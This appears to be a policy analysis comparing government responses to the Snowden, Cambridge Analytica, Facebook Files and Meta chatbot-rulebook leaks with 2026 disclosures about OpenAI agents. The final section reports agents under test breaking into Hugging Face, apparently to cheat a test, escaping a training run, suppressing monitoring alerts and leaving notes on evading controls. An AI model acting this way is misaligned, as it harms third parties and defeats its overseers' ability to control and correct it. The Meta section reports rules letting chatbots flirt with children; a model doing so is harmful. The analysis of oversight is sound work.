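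Lawsuits may have mattered more than the fear of another leak. The advice in the four documents came after federal courts had begun to combine the private suits against Meta in October 2022, and the lawyers said they were worried about how investigators and plaintiffs might use the research. Closing a discussion group makes it harder for an employee to leak research but doesn't stop a court from ordering its release, while changing the wording protects the company in both cases. The restrictions of October 2021 therefore look like a reaction to Haugen, while the edits of 2022 and 2023 look mostly like a reaction to litigation, some of which her documents had helped to start.

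On this evidence, the leak probably tightened controls that already existed and extended them to more of the company's research. Yearly counts since 2018 of the studies that Meta's lawyers approved, changed and refused would test this much better than people's recollections. Meta's figure of almost 180 approved studies only covers the period since 2022, so it can't be used to compare the years before and after the leak.

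## How quickly the Snowden and Cambridge Analytica leaks led to government action

Two earlier leaks help show whether five years without a federal law is unusual. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance of communications. Congress changed surveillance law two years later. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion 16 months later, but Congress passed no law in response.

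| Leak | First official inquiry | Main use of existing powers | First new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, June 2013 | Under 2 weeks | 7 months, when President Obama limited searches of phone records | 2 years (USA FREEDOM Act) |
| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | 9 days | 16 months (FTC penalty) | 3 months in California, none from Congress |
| Facebook Files, September 2021 | 17 days | 4 years 11 months (multistate settlement) | 1 year in California, none from Congress |

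The Facebook Files led to an inquiry about as quickly as the other two leaks. Penalties took much longer, and neither the Facebook Files nor the Cambridge Analytica leak led to a federal law. None of the three leaks led to a binding measure within weeks, although AI 2027 assumes a leak would.

### Snowden and the phone records

The Guardian's first story, on 5 June 2013, revealed a secret court order that made a division of the phone company Verizon give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. The records listed numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 counter-terrorism law that let investigators demand business records relevant to an investigation. Its lawyers had argued in secret that every call record was relevant because analysts couldn't know in advance which they would need.

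The court order Snowden leaked was stronger evidence than Facebook's surveys because critics objected to the order itself and didn't have to argue about sample sizes. Three months before the leak, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

NSA officials were answering questions in Congress within two weeks of the first Snowden story. In August Obama announced a review group, and in December its five members recommended that the government stop storing Americans' phone records. That same week a federal judge in Washington ruled that the collection probably violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. He suspended his order so that the government could appeal, and the NSA kept collecting the records. Eleven days after his ruling, a judge in New York upheld the programme.

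In January 2014 Obama told the NSA to get a court's approval before searching its database of phone records, and limited analysts to shorter chains of calls. Neither change required a new law. He could also have ended the programme without Congress, because the secret court authorised it for only about 90 days at a time and the government could have stopped asking for renewals. Instead he asked Congress to change the law, perhaps to share the responsibility, and his administration kept renewing the programme for more than a year.

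### How an expiring statute forced a vote

Members of Congress first introduced the USA FREEDOM Act in 2013, after Snowden's disclosure, as the American Booksellers Association's *Senate Passes USA FREEDOM Act by 67–32 Vote* recounts. The House passed a weakened version in May 2014. In November the Senate fell two votes short of the 60 needed to take up its own version, with only four Republicans in favour. Seventeen months after the leak, the bill was in much the same position as KOSA is now.

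But Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. When a reform fails, the old law normally stays in place, but this one would lapse if Congress passed nothing. In November 2014, a senator who wanted the NSA to keep collecting everything, but preferred reform to expiry, could block the reform and keep the existing programme. By late May 2015, blocking it risked expiry.

According to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*, the bill's sponsors had by then negotiated a compromise that won over many civil liberties groups, the intelligence agencies and the administration. On 7 May a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The judges did not order the NSA to stop, partly because Congress was about to decide. The House passed the bill six days later, 338 to 88.

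Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, wanted to renew the old powers unchanged but ran out of time. Rand Paul, who wanted them to end, blocked a vote, and they lapsed on the night of Sunday 31 May (Scanlon, 2015, *Senate Votes to Overhaul NSA ‘Spy’ Program*). Two days later the Senate passed the bill 67 to 32, with 23 Republicans in favour, and Obama signed it that evening.

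The appeals court's ruling and the compromise text must have won some of those votes. But the November 2014 elections had made the Senate more Republican, which should have made the bill harder to pass, and the approaching deadline is the most plausible reason it became easier. Eleven years later Paul used a similar objection against KOSA, but that delay hurt the people who wanted a new law rather than, as in 2015, those who wanted to keep an old one.

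A deadline doesn't guarantee reform, though. Section 215 had also been about to expire in 2011, two years before the leak, and Congress extended it for four years without ending the bulk collection, which most Americans knew nothing about. Snowden's documents also exposed PRISM, through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Facebook and other internet companies under a different provision, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 was due to expire too, and in January 2018 Congress extended it for six years with few new limits. It allows the NSA to target only foreigners abroad, which probably made it easier to defend to American voters.

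The new statute banned bulk collection under Section 215 and two other powers. It also ruled out demands for all the records from a state, city or zip code, according to *USA Freedom Act*, a congressional summary. The phone companies kept the records, and investigators could still demand the records of particular people or groups. The NSA had six months to end its programme, according to The Washington Times (2015), so the programme continued until almost two and a half years after the Guardian's story. Even so, the IAPP (2015), an association of privacy professionals, called the act the first major national security reform since the attacks of 2001.

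### The EU's data protection law

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, before Snowden's documents appeared. The proposal would require companies to get explicit consent before collecting people's data and let regulators fine them up to 2% of their worldwide income.

Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that companies were winning the fight over the regulation until Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013. He applies the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics", which holds that business has less power over an issue when the public pays attention to it. To measure attention, Rossi counted articles about internet privacy in leading newspapers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain between January 2012 and March 2014. He found that the disclosures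 tripled the coverage.

Before the leak, companies had run what several officials called an unprecedented lobbying campaign. Facebook's team in Brussels was led by a former member of the European Parliament who had founded a forum where members met technology companies. By May 2013 the committee responsible had received more than 3,000 amendments and postponed its vote. Jan Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the text, said that more than 80% of the amendments proposed from outside Parliament came from businesses. He feared the new law would be weaker than the one it was meant to replace.

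On 7 June newspapers printed the PRISM documents, which named Facebook, Google and Microsoft among the companies whose data the NSA could obtain. This made it harder for the companies to ask legislators to trust them with personal data, and the US government, which had been lobbying on their side, became an embarrassment to them. Conservative members who had resisted the proposal began asking for a clause against American surveillance. The committee approved a strengthened text that October with one vote against, and the full Parliament passed it in March 2014 with 621 votes in favour.

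Changes to the law's text give Rossi's account some independent support. The Commission proposed a maximum fine of 2% of worldwide turnover, Parliament raised it to 5%, and the final law set it at 4%. The final law also restricts companies from handing over Europeans' data on the orders of a foreign court or agency, which the 2012 proposal did not. Good Authority, a political science website, likewise credits Snowden with helping consumer advocates reverse the course of the lobbying.

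Still, nobody knows how the committee would have voted without the leak, because members had not yet reached the amendments when it came. Albrecht and the privacy groups also had a reason to sound alarmed in the spring of 2013. The case that Snowden strengthened the law is good, but "saved" in Rossi's title overstates the evidence.

The GDPR was already in progress when the Snowden leaks began, but the EU still took almost three years from the first story to adopt it. Member governments did not agree on a position until June 2015, the EU adopted the law in April 2016, and companies had to comply from May 2018. The Digital Services Act was also in progress when the Facebook Files appeared. The EU adopted it 13 months after the first article, but it was much closer to completion when the leak came.

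A court acted sooner than the legislators. In June 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could read it. His case needed no new statute, but it took two years and four months. In October 2015, the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, the agreement that thousands of companies used to transfer data to the United States. The political scientist Tarrow lists the ruling among the effects of Snowden's disclosures.

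### Cambridge Analytica and the FTC's order

On 17 March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times published accounts, supported by documents, from Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. A personality quiz app on Facebook had collected data on the roughly 270,000 people who installed it and on their friends, up to 87 million people in total by Facebook's later estimate. Cambridge Analytica had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

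The Guardian had reported on the data collection in December 2015, when Cambridge Analytica was working for Ted Cruz, but little happened. By 2018 Trump was president, and an insider was willing to give his name. Facebook's shares fell about 14% in the first week after the 2018 reports, similar to their fall over three weeks in 2021 after the Facebook Files.

The FTC confirmed on 26 March that it was investigating, and Zuckerberg testified to the Senate on 10 April and to the House the next day. The agency had an unusual advantage because Facebook had settled earlier privacy charges in 2012 by accepting an order not to misrepresent how it protected users' information. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but breaking an FTC order carries civil penalties, so the agency had to prove only that Facebook had violated the 2012 order.

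On 24 July 2019 the FTC announced the $5 billion penalty, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook also had to set up a privacy committee on its board, review new products for privacy risks and give an outside assessor more access. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they considered it too lenient. The settlement left Facebook free to collect as much data as before, so it belongs at step three rather than step five on the scale of government responses.

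The SEC announced a $100 million settlement the same day. Facebook had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew this had already happened. Haugen's lawyers also accused the company of misleading investors, but with no visible result. The Cambridge Analytica case was easier because it concerned a specific event that Facebook had known about for more than two years, and the share price fell sharply when the story broke.

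In October 2018, Britain's data protection regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law that applied when the breach took place. Under the GDPR, which had taken effect that May, the fine could have exceeded £1 billion.

According to Brookings' *Could the Facebook papers close the deal on privacy legislation?*, Facebook was a subject of some 70 congressional hearings between Zuckerberg's first appearance and late 2021. Several members of Congress introduced privacy bills, but negotiations stalled over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals could sue. The article, published by an institution that receives money from Facebook, said in 2021 that a broad privacy law had never been so close. The EFF was more sceptical that autumn. It described a routine in which a scandal breaks, Zuckerberg testifies, and Congress does nothing, though it hoped that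 Haugen's documents might be different. More than eight years after Wylie came forward, the United States still has no general federal privacy law.

### California's 103 days

California passed a privacy law on 28 June 2018, 103 days after the Cambridge Analytica stories. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had begun work on a privacy measure for the November ballot well before the leak. After Zuckerberg testified, Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the measure. Mactaggart then offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a similar law by 28 June, the last day he could withdraw it.

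Technology companies disliked the bill but disliked the ballot measure more, partly because a measure approved by voters would be much harder for legislators to amend. The legislature passed the bill unanimously on the last possible day, a week after its sponsors published the text, and the governor signed it within hours.

The Cambridge Analytica leak helped by making California's ballot measure look likely to win. It led to a state law within three months but no federal law in eight years, so public anger can't explain the difference. In California, Mactaggart had already drafted a law and could set a deadline after which the companies would be worse off.

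### Two centuries of corporate scandals

A few famous cases can mislead, because people remember the scandals that produced laws. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, assembled a much larger set from 26 countries between 1800 and 2015, though records for many of the countries start later. They searched leading newspapers' archives and earlier scholarship, then asked local experts to check the results. They counted an event as a scandal if people condemned a company's conduct as morally or legally wrong, outsiders such as shareholders suffered material harm, and the press covered it prominently. They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 new regulations, mostly on accounting and investor protection.

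They then tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped predict a new regulation in a given year, controlling for past regulation, national income and inflation. A country with a scandal in each of those years was about 6 percentage points more likely to regulate than a country with none, compared with an average chance of 21% in any year. On that estimate, one year with a scandal adds only about 2 points.

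So scandals do seem to lead to regulation, but weakly. The pattern was also uneven:

- Scandals predicted regulation significantly in 14 of the 26 countries. The United States was not one of them, although the estimate there was positive.
- The relationship was clearer in emerging markets than in developed ones.
- Scandals had no significant effect after 1970. Hail and colleagues point out that scandals had become so common by then that there were few quiet years to compare them with. Britain had only six.
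- Regulation predicted later scandals too. New rules may make misconduct easier to identify, or companies may move it somewhere the rules don't reach.

Hail and colleagues do not give the typical time between a scandal and a regulation. They got similar results when they allowed an extra year or two for a response, which fits a slow legislative process, but they leave the timing to future research. They also do not give the share of scandals that led to a law, because they did not match each regulation to the scandal that might have caused it. For example, a rule on pension accounting would count as following a bribery scandal if it came soon enough.

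The study's design shows which events tend to come first, but it can't prove that one caused the other. A third factor, such as the growth of stock markets, could produce more of both. The study also treats a year with one minor fraud the same as a year with many, and doesn't separate misconduct exposed by insiders from misconduct that came out in other ways. Its scandals mostly hurt investors, who can say how much money they lost. It is therefore only a rough guide to the Facebook Files, but it gives no reason to expect that a scandal will usually produce a law.

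### Who loses from delay

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts, is the quickest federal statute among the examples that Hail and colleagues discuss. President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July 2002, eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. The House had passed one version in April, and a Senate committee had approved another a week before the telecoms company WorldCom admitted on 25 June to a huge accounting fraud. Congress could finish the law within five weeks of that admission because it had already done most of the work in response to Enron. The Senate had no comparable bill on teenagers' mental health when Haugen testified.

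Having a bill in progress is not enough by itself, since the British Online Safety Bill still took another two years to pass. Deadlines seem to matter more, but only when missing them hurts the people who would otherwise block the bill. Delay would have hurt the defenders of surveillance in 2015 and the technology companies in California in 2018. KOSA also had a deadline, the end of the Congress in January 2025, but missing it hurt only the bill's supporters.

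Existing powers work best against a company that has already agreed to an order, as Facebook had with the FTC in 2012. But the FTC's orders covered privacy, not research on teenagers. If Facebook had also promised the FTC to be truthful about its products' effects on young people, the agency could have treated the Facebook Files as evidence that it had broken an order, as it did with Wylie's leak.

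## The 2025 leak of Meta's rules for AI chatbots

Officials responded faster to Meta's next big leak, which concerned AI, than they had to the Facebook Files. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rulebook for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages and allowed them to hold romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an inquiry the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to the AI industry within two weeks. Nearly 16 months later, Congress still has not passed a law on chatbots.

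Jeff Horwitz, who co-wrote the Wall Street Journal's 2021 article on Instagram, reported the story. Reuters did not say who had shown it the document.

### What the rules allowed

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the two stories that Reuters published that day. Meta's rulebook set out which answers the staff and contractors who train its chatbots should accept. One rule allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and the examples included lines of romantic role play with a minor. In another example, a bot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old.

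The rules barred bots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also barred bots from describing sexual acts to a child during role play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Other rules let bots give false medical information, such as the claim that doctors treat advanced colon cancer with quartz crystals, or write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

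Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone, who had questioned Haugen's expertise in 2021, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults, and declined to release the revised version.

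Rules that had passed so many reviewers seem unlikely to have been simple errors. Meta had a better defence in the document itself, which stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The rulebook therefore shows what Meta permitted, but not how often its bots flirted with children. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the bots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers.

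The second Reuters story was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had never fully recovered from a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" told him she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her, and died in March 2025. Many readers learned of his death and the rules about children on the same day, though those rules had nothing to do with his death.

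### How long each response took

| Days after the story | Response | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into Meta | No published findings |
| 11 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | A warning, with no deadline attached |
| 28 | FTC orders seven companies to provide information | No published report |
| 60 | California enacts SB 243 | In force since January 2026 |
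| 75 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act | Out of committee since April 2026 |
| 258 | Senators introduce the CHATBOT Act | Out of committee since August 2026 |
| 440 | New York restricts companion chatbots for minors | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Hawley chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime, so he could open an inquiry without anyone's approval. In a letter to Zuckerberg, he demanded every draft of the rulebook, Meta's internal reviews of the risks to minors, and records of who had changed the rules and why (Hawley, 2025). He gave Meta until 19 September. The letter was a request, which Meta could refuse more easily than a subpoena. *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta's AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, by the AI auditing company BABL AI, reports that Zuckerberg declined to testify and that Meta handed over some material. Hawley will lose the chair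 in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

Brazil also acted on the first day, giving Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, as PPC Land reported. An influencer's video earlier that month had already angered Brazilians about the sexualisation of children online, so the leak may have been only part of the reason Brazil acted.

The attorneys general sent their letter, published by their national association (NAAG, 2025), to Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and nine others. They promised to use "every facet of our authority" to protect children. But they asked for no documents, so the letter counts only as attention, the first step on the scale of government responses. Texas had gone further a week earlier by investigating Meta and Character.AI, a start-up that makes companion chatbots. That investigation was about privacy and bots that posed as mental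 health services, not romantic conversations with children.

The FTC (2025) began a formal inquiry by sending compulsory orders to seven companies, counting Instagram separately from its owner, Meta. It asked how they approve chatbot characters, test for harm to children and make money from engagement. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. Such studies are slow. The FTC ordered social media companies to answer similar questions in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In 2026 it opened a separate investigation of AI companies, but that one concerns systems that act beyond their instructions (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

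Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. Companies that offer companion chatbots in California must make clear that the user is talking to a machine, have a plan for users who mention suicide, and every three hours remind users they know to be minors to take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the bots from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Much of the romantic conversation that Meta's rules allowed would not break this law.

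On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots away from minors if the bots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexual conversations. He feared it would amount to a total ban. Overwhelming pressure on politicians from the leak would have made that veto much harder.

### The lawsuits and the earlier bills

Several families were suing chatbot companies at the time, and their cases also pushed officials to act. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025, three months before the leak, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*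 reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and promised new safety features for users under 18.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. They filed 12 days after the Reuters story and a day after the attorneys general wrote their letter, so the case can't have influenced the letter or Hawley's decision to open an inquiry. Hawley and the attorneys general both named Meta's document as their reason for acting. The attorneys general also mentioned two older lawsuits, but as further examples.

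The two influences are much harder to tell apart after 26 August. On 16 September Hawley's subcommittee heard from parents, including Garcia and Raine's father, who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths or injuries. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025) records that he extended his demands to other companies two days later. Meta's rulebook could not justify that extension, since it contained nothing about them. When Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October, he talked about chatbots encouraging suicide.

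The FTC's announcement mentioned neither the leak nor the lawsuits. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), a law firm briefing, notes that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of companion bots. The agency might have ordered one anyway, perhaps months later.

The leak contributed least to SB 243. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, had introduced the bill in January 2025, more than six months before Reuters published, and Garcia campaigned for it. The final votes came in September, so the leak may have increased support for it. But legislators also weakened the bill before it passed, removing a ban on unpredictable rewards that keep users chatting. New York and Maine had already passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

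The leak clearly set off the responses of the first 11 days and probably played some part in those of the next two months. By 2026, it is hard to find any trace of it in what senators said about their bills.

### Why officials acted sooner than in 2021

In 2021 Facebook could argue about what its surveys meant, but Meta's chatbot rules left far less to dispute. Anyone could read the rule and decide whether it was wrong, and before the story appeared Meta had already conceded that it was. Jonathan Skrmetti, the Tennessee Republican who led the attorneys general, explained the difference in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). He argued that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that people at Meta had adopted guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming".

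Officials were again careless with details. Hawley combined two of the rulebook's examples into one remark about an eight-year-old. The attorneys general wrote that Meta had approved romantic role play with children "as young as eight", but the example with the eight-year-old was a comment on the child's body, not role play. Hawley later claimed that more than 70% of American children "are now using" AI chatbots. The figure seems to come from a Common Sense Media survey. Senator Markey's office described the survey more accurately in a letter, which said that 72% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot at least once. Mistakes like these gave Facebook something to rebut in 2021, but they hardly mattered in 2025 because the accurate version was bad enough.

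An earlier news story gives a rough idea of how much the document itself added. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's bots engaged in sexual talk with teenagers, and many of the attorneys general wrote to Meta about it in May. But the written rule brought 44 of them together and led Hawley to open an inquiry the day after the leak was reported. Both stories described largely the same behaviour by the bots. The story about the leak also described a death, which makes the comparison less clear, though the attorneys general didn't mention it.

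The subject also mattered, because almost no politician will defend chatbots flirting with children, whereas some people did defend Instagram's effect on teenagers. The attorneys general thought some of the conduct might even be criminal.

They also had practice, because by August 2025 most states were already suing Meta over Instagram and their lawyers knew which internal records to ask for. The attorneys general admitted that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs had been too slow, and added, "Lesson learned." Markey had asked Meta about teenagers and chatbots as early as September 2023. If the Facebook Files helped to create these habits, they had a delayed effect on AI that doesn't appear in any statute.

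The speed of the response is easy to exaggerate, however, because letters are quick to write. The Senate held its first hearing 17 days after the Facebook Files began, but did not hold one until 33 days after the chatbot story, partly because senators were away for August.

### Federal bills and state laws

The GUARD Act, by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is one of the two leading federal bills. It would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and require companies to check users' ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. A House version was still waiting for a committee vote when that article appeared. Engadget's *Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approves AI chatbot age verification* suggested that the unanimous vote might carry the bill through the Senate quickly,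 but that has not happened.

The CHATBOT Act would leave the decision to parents. Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced it the day before that vote, with John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California. Companies would have to offer "family accounts" that let parents control a child's use of chatbots, with the most protective settings on by default. Parents could monitor conversations, and companies could not target advertising at minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Introduces Bills Targeting Kids' AI Safety and Literacy* (2026). Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots sharing obscene material with minors or helping them kill themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

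The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August 2026, the same day as KOSA. It also approved Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would normally stop chatbots from keeping a minor's personal information for more than 30 days. However, Broadband Breakfast reports that the committee removed the FTC's power to write the rules.

Curtis and Schiff introduced another bill in June 2026, two months after co-sponsoring the CHATBOT Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Two more senators followed in July. Senators agree, as they did at Haugen's hearing, that children need protection, but they still haven't settled on one proposal. None of the bills appears to have had a vote in the full Senate, and like KOSA they will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

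The objections are familiar from KOSA. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) states the EFF's complaint in its title. The group also thinks that the GUARD Act, even after revisions, threatens privacy and free expression. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns against copying age checks and bans from social media bills. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, and prefers transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. She is probably right that bans would deprive some children of a useful tool, but her argument is weaker against a rule that only forbids chatbots to flirt with children.

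Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. States were free to pass them because Congress had rejected a Meta-backed ban on state AI regulation six weeks before the leak. The law New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 comes closest to prohibiting what Meta's rulebook allowed. Under it, a chatbot may not tell users under 18 that it is human or has a personal relationship with them, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026).

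That law also forbids "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either, as The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out. Federal judges had blocked parts of California's design code in March for similar vagueness, so New York will probably have to defend its wording in court.

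## Government responses to the 2026 disclosures about OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task without a person directing each step. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet. Other incidents became public over the next four months. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

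The disclosures are the closest real event to the leak in AI 2027. AI systems at a leading American company did things their developers had not intended, and Congress, the states and the president had to decide how to respond. But the danger was much smaller than in the story. The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on their test, and Hugging Face said they reached only five customer datasets. By 4 December 2026, officials had opened several inquiries and California had sued OpenAI, but Congress had passed no law in response and no official appears to have gained a vote in the company's decisions.

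### Who made each incident public

Hugging Face and OpenAI themselves disclosed most of what the public learned. Outside evaluators, California's lawyers and unnamed insiders who spoke to Reuters added the rest.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | The victim |
| 21 July | The intruder was an OpenAI agent under test | OpenAI |
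| 24 July | OpenAI had failed to notice the attack while it was going on | Insiders, through Reuters |
| 26 August | Detailed accounts of the break-in | OpenAI, and separately two outside evaluators |
| Late September | Another agent had escaped during a training run on 20 September | OpenAI |
| 28 September | OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal |
| Early October | Agents in use inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts | OpenAI |
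| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | California's attorney general, in a lawsuit |

OpenAI had little choice about making the first disclosure. Fifteen attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Hugging Face had detected the break-in and told the FBI before the company knew its own agents were responsible.

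The Reuters story comes closest to a leak. Its sources also described notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's controls. The sources revealed internal information, presumably without permission, but no set of documents like Haugen's has appeared. The Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra may also have come from insiders, since the newspaper seems to have published it before OpenAI announced anything.

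The outside evaluators were METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. They could examine only what OpenAI let them see. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describe the evaluators' investigation as incomplete and limited in scope.

The figure of 80 incidents is the most serious revelation about OpenAI's candour. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of them, about a third, by the time of the lawsuit. That total doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested it. OpenAI had given the total to the state's investigators, whereas Facebook sent two senators none of its internal studies when they asked for them in 2021.

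Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that the company had none and that other companies didn't either.

The break-in at Hugging Face became public because a victim outside OpenAI noticed it. If an agent misbehaves only inside its developer's own systems, as the saboteur Agent-4 does in the scenario AI 2027, there is no outside victim to notice. Outsiders would then have to learn of it from the company, an investigator with legal powers, or a whistleblower.

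### How far each response went

The table counts days from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. It uses the same five steps as for the Facebook Files, from public attention (step one) to control over the company's decisions (step five).

| Days | Response | Step | Did the disclosures cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | 1 | Perhaps the timing of the first, but not the second |
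| 18 | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI | 2, barely | Yes |
| 35 | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | 2 | Yes |
| 55 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | 2 | Yes |
| 75 | Six companies sign a White House accord | 1 | Probably in part |
| 80 | President Trump names a head for a "Super Intelligence Force" | 1 | Unclear |
| 91 | News breaks that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | In part, since the inquiry is older |
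| 123 | California sues OpenAI | 3, if a court grants an order | Yes |

### Whether OpenAI or the government moved first

In their letter of 3 August, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. This was the first known request that OpenAI stop doing something. Four days later, OpenAI said it had paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

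No government had compelled OpenAI to do any of this. Alabama issued the first known subpoena about the break-in on 20 August. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI had announced its slowdown the week before the state made its investigation public.

The threat of government action may still have influenced the company. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike both rogue software and lawsuits. It also had a technical reason to stop, since it had failed to contain its agents. There is no public evidence of which of these mattered most.

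OpenAI alone decided when the first pause would end, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. An agent escaped on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, much faster than in July, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause on further training and testing of its most capable models and on any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to the escape of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

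OpenAI therefore acted before any official who could have forced it to. In AI 2027, the leaders of the fictional company OpenBrain hesitate until the committee votes. OpenAI was more cautious, at least about releasing a product.

The news about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a public release, while the fictional committee votes on internal use, which matters more. A company that keeps a model off the market loses some revenue but can still use the model for its own research. The September pause is a better example of a company giving up something valuable because it restricted internal use, though only OpenAI could say how strictly.

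### Letters, a subpoena and a lawsuit from the states

State officials were already investigating OpenAI when the agents escaped, and the break-in gave them a more dramatic subject. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a coalition of attorneys general had requested information from the company on a wide range of topics.

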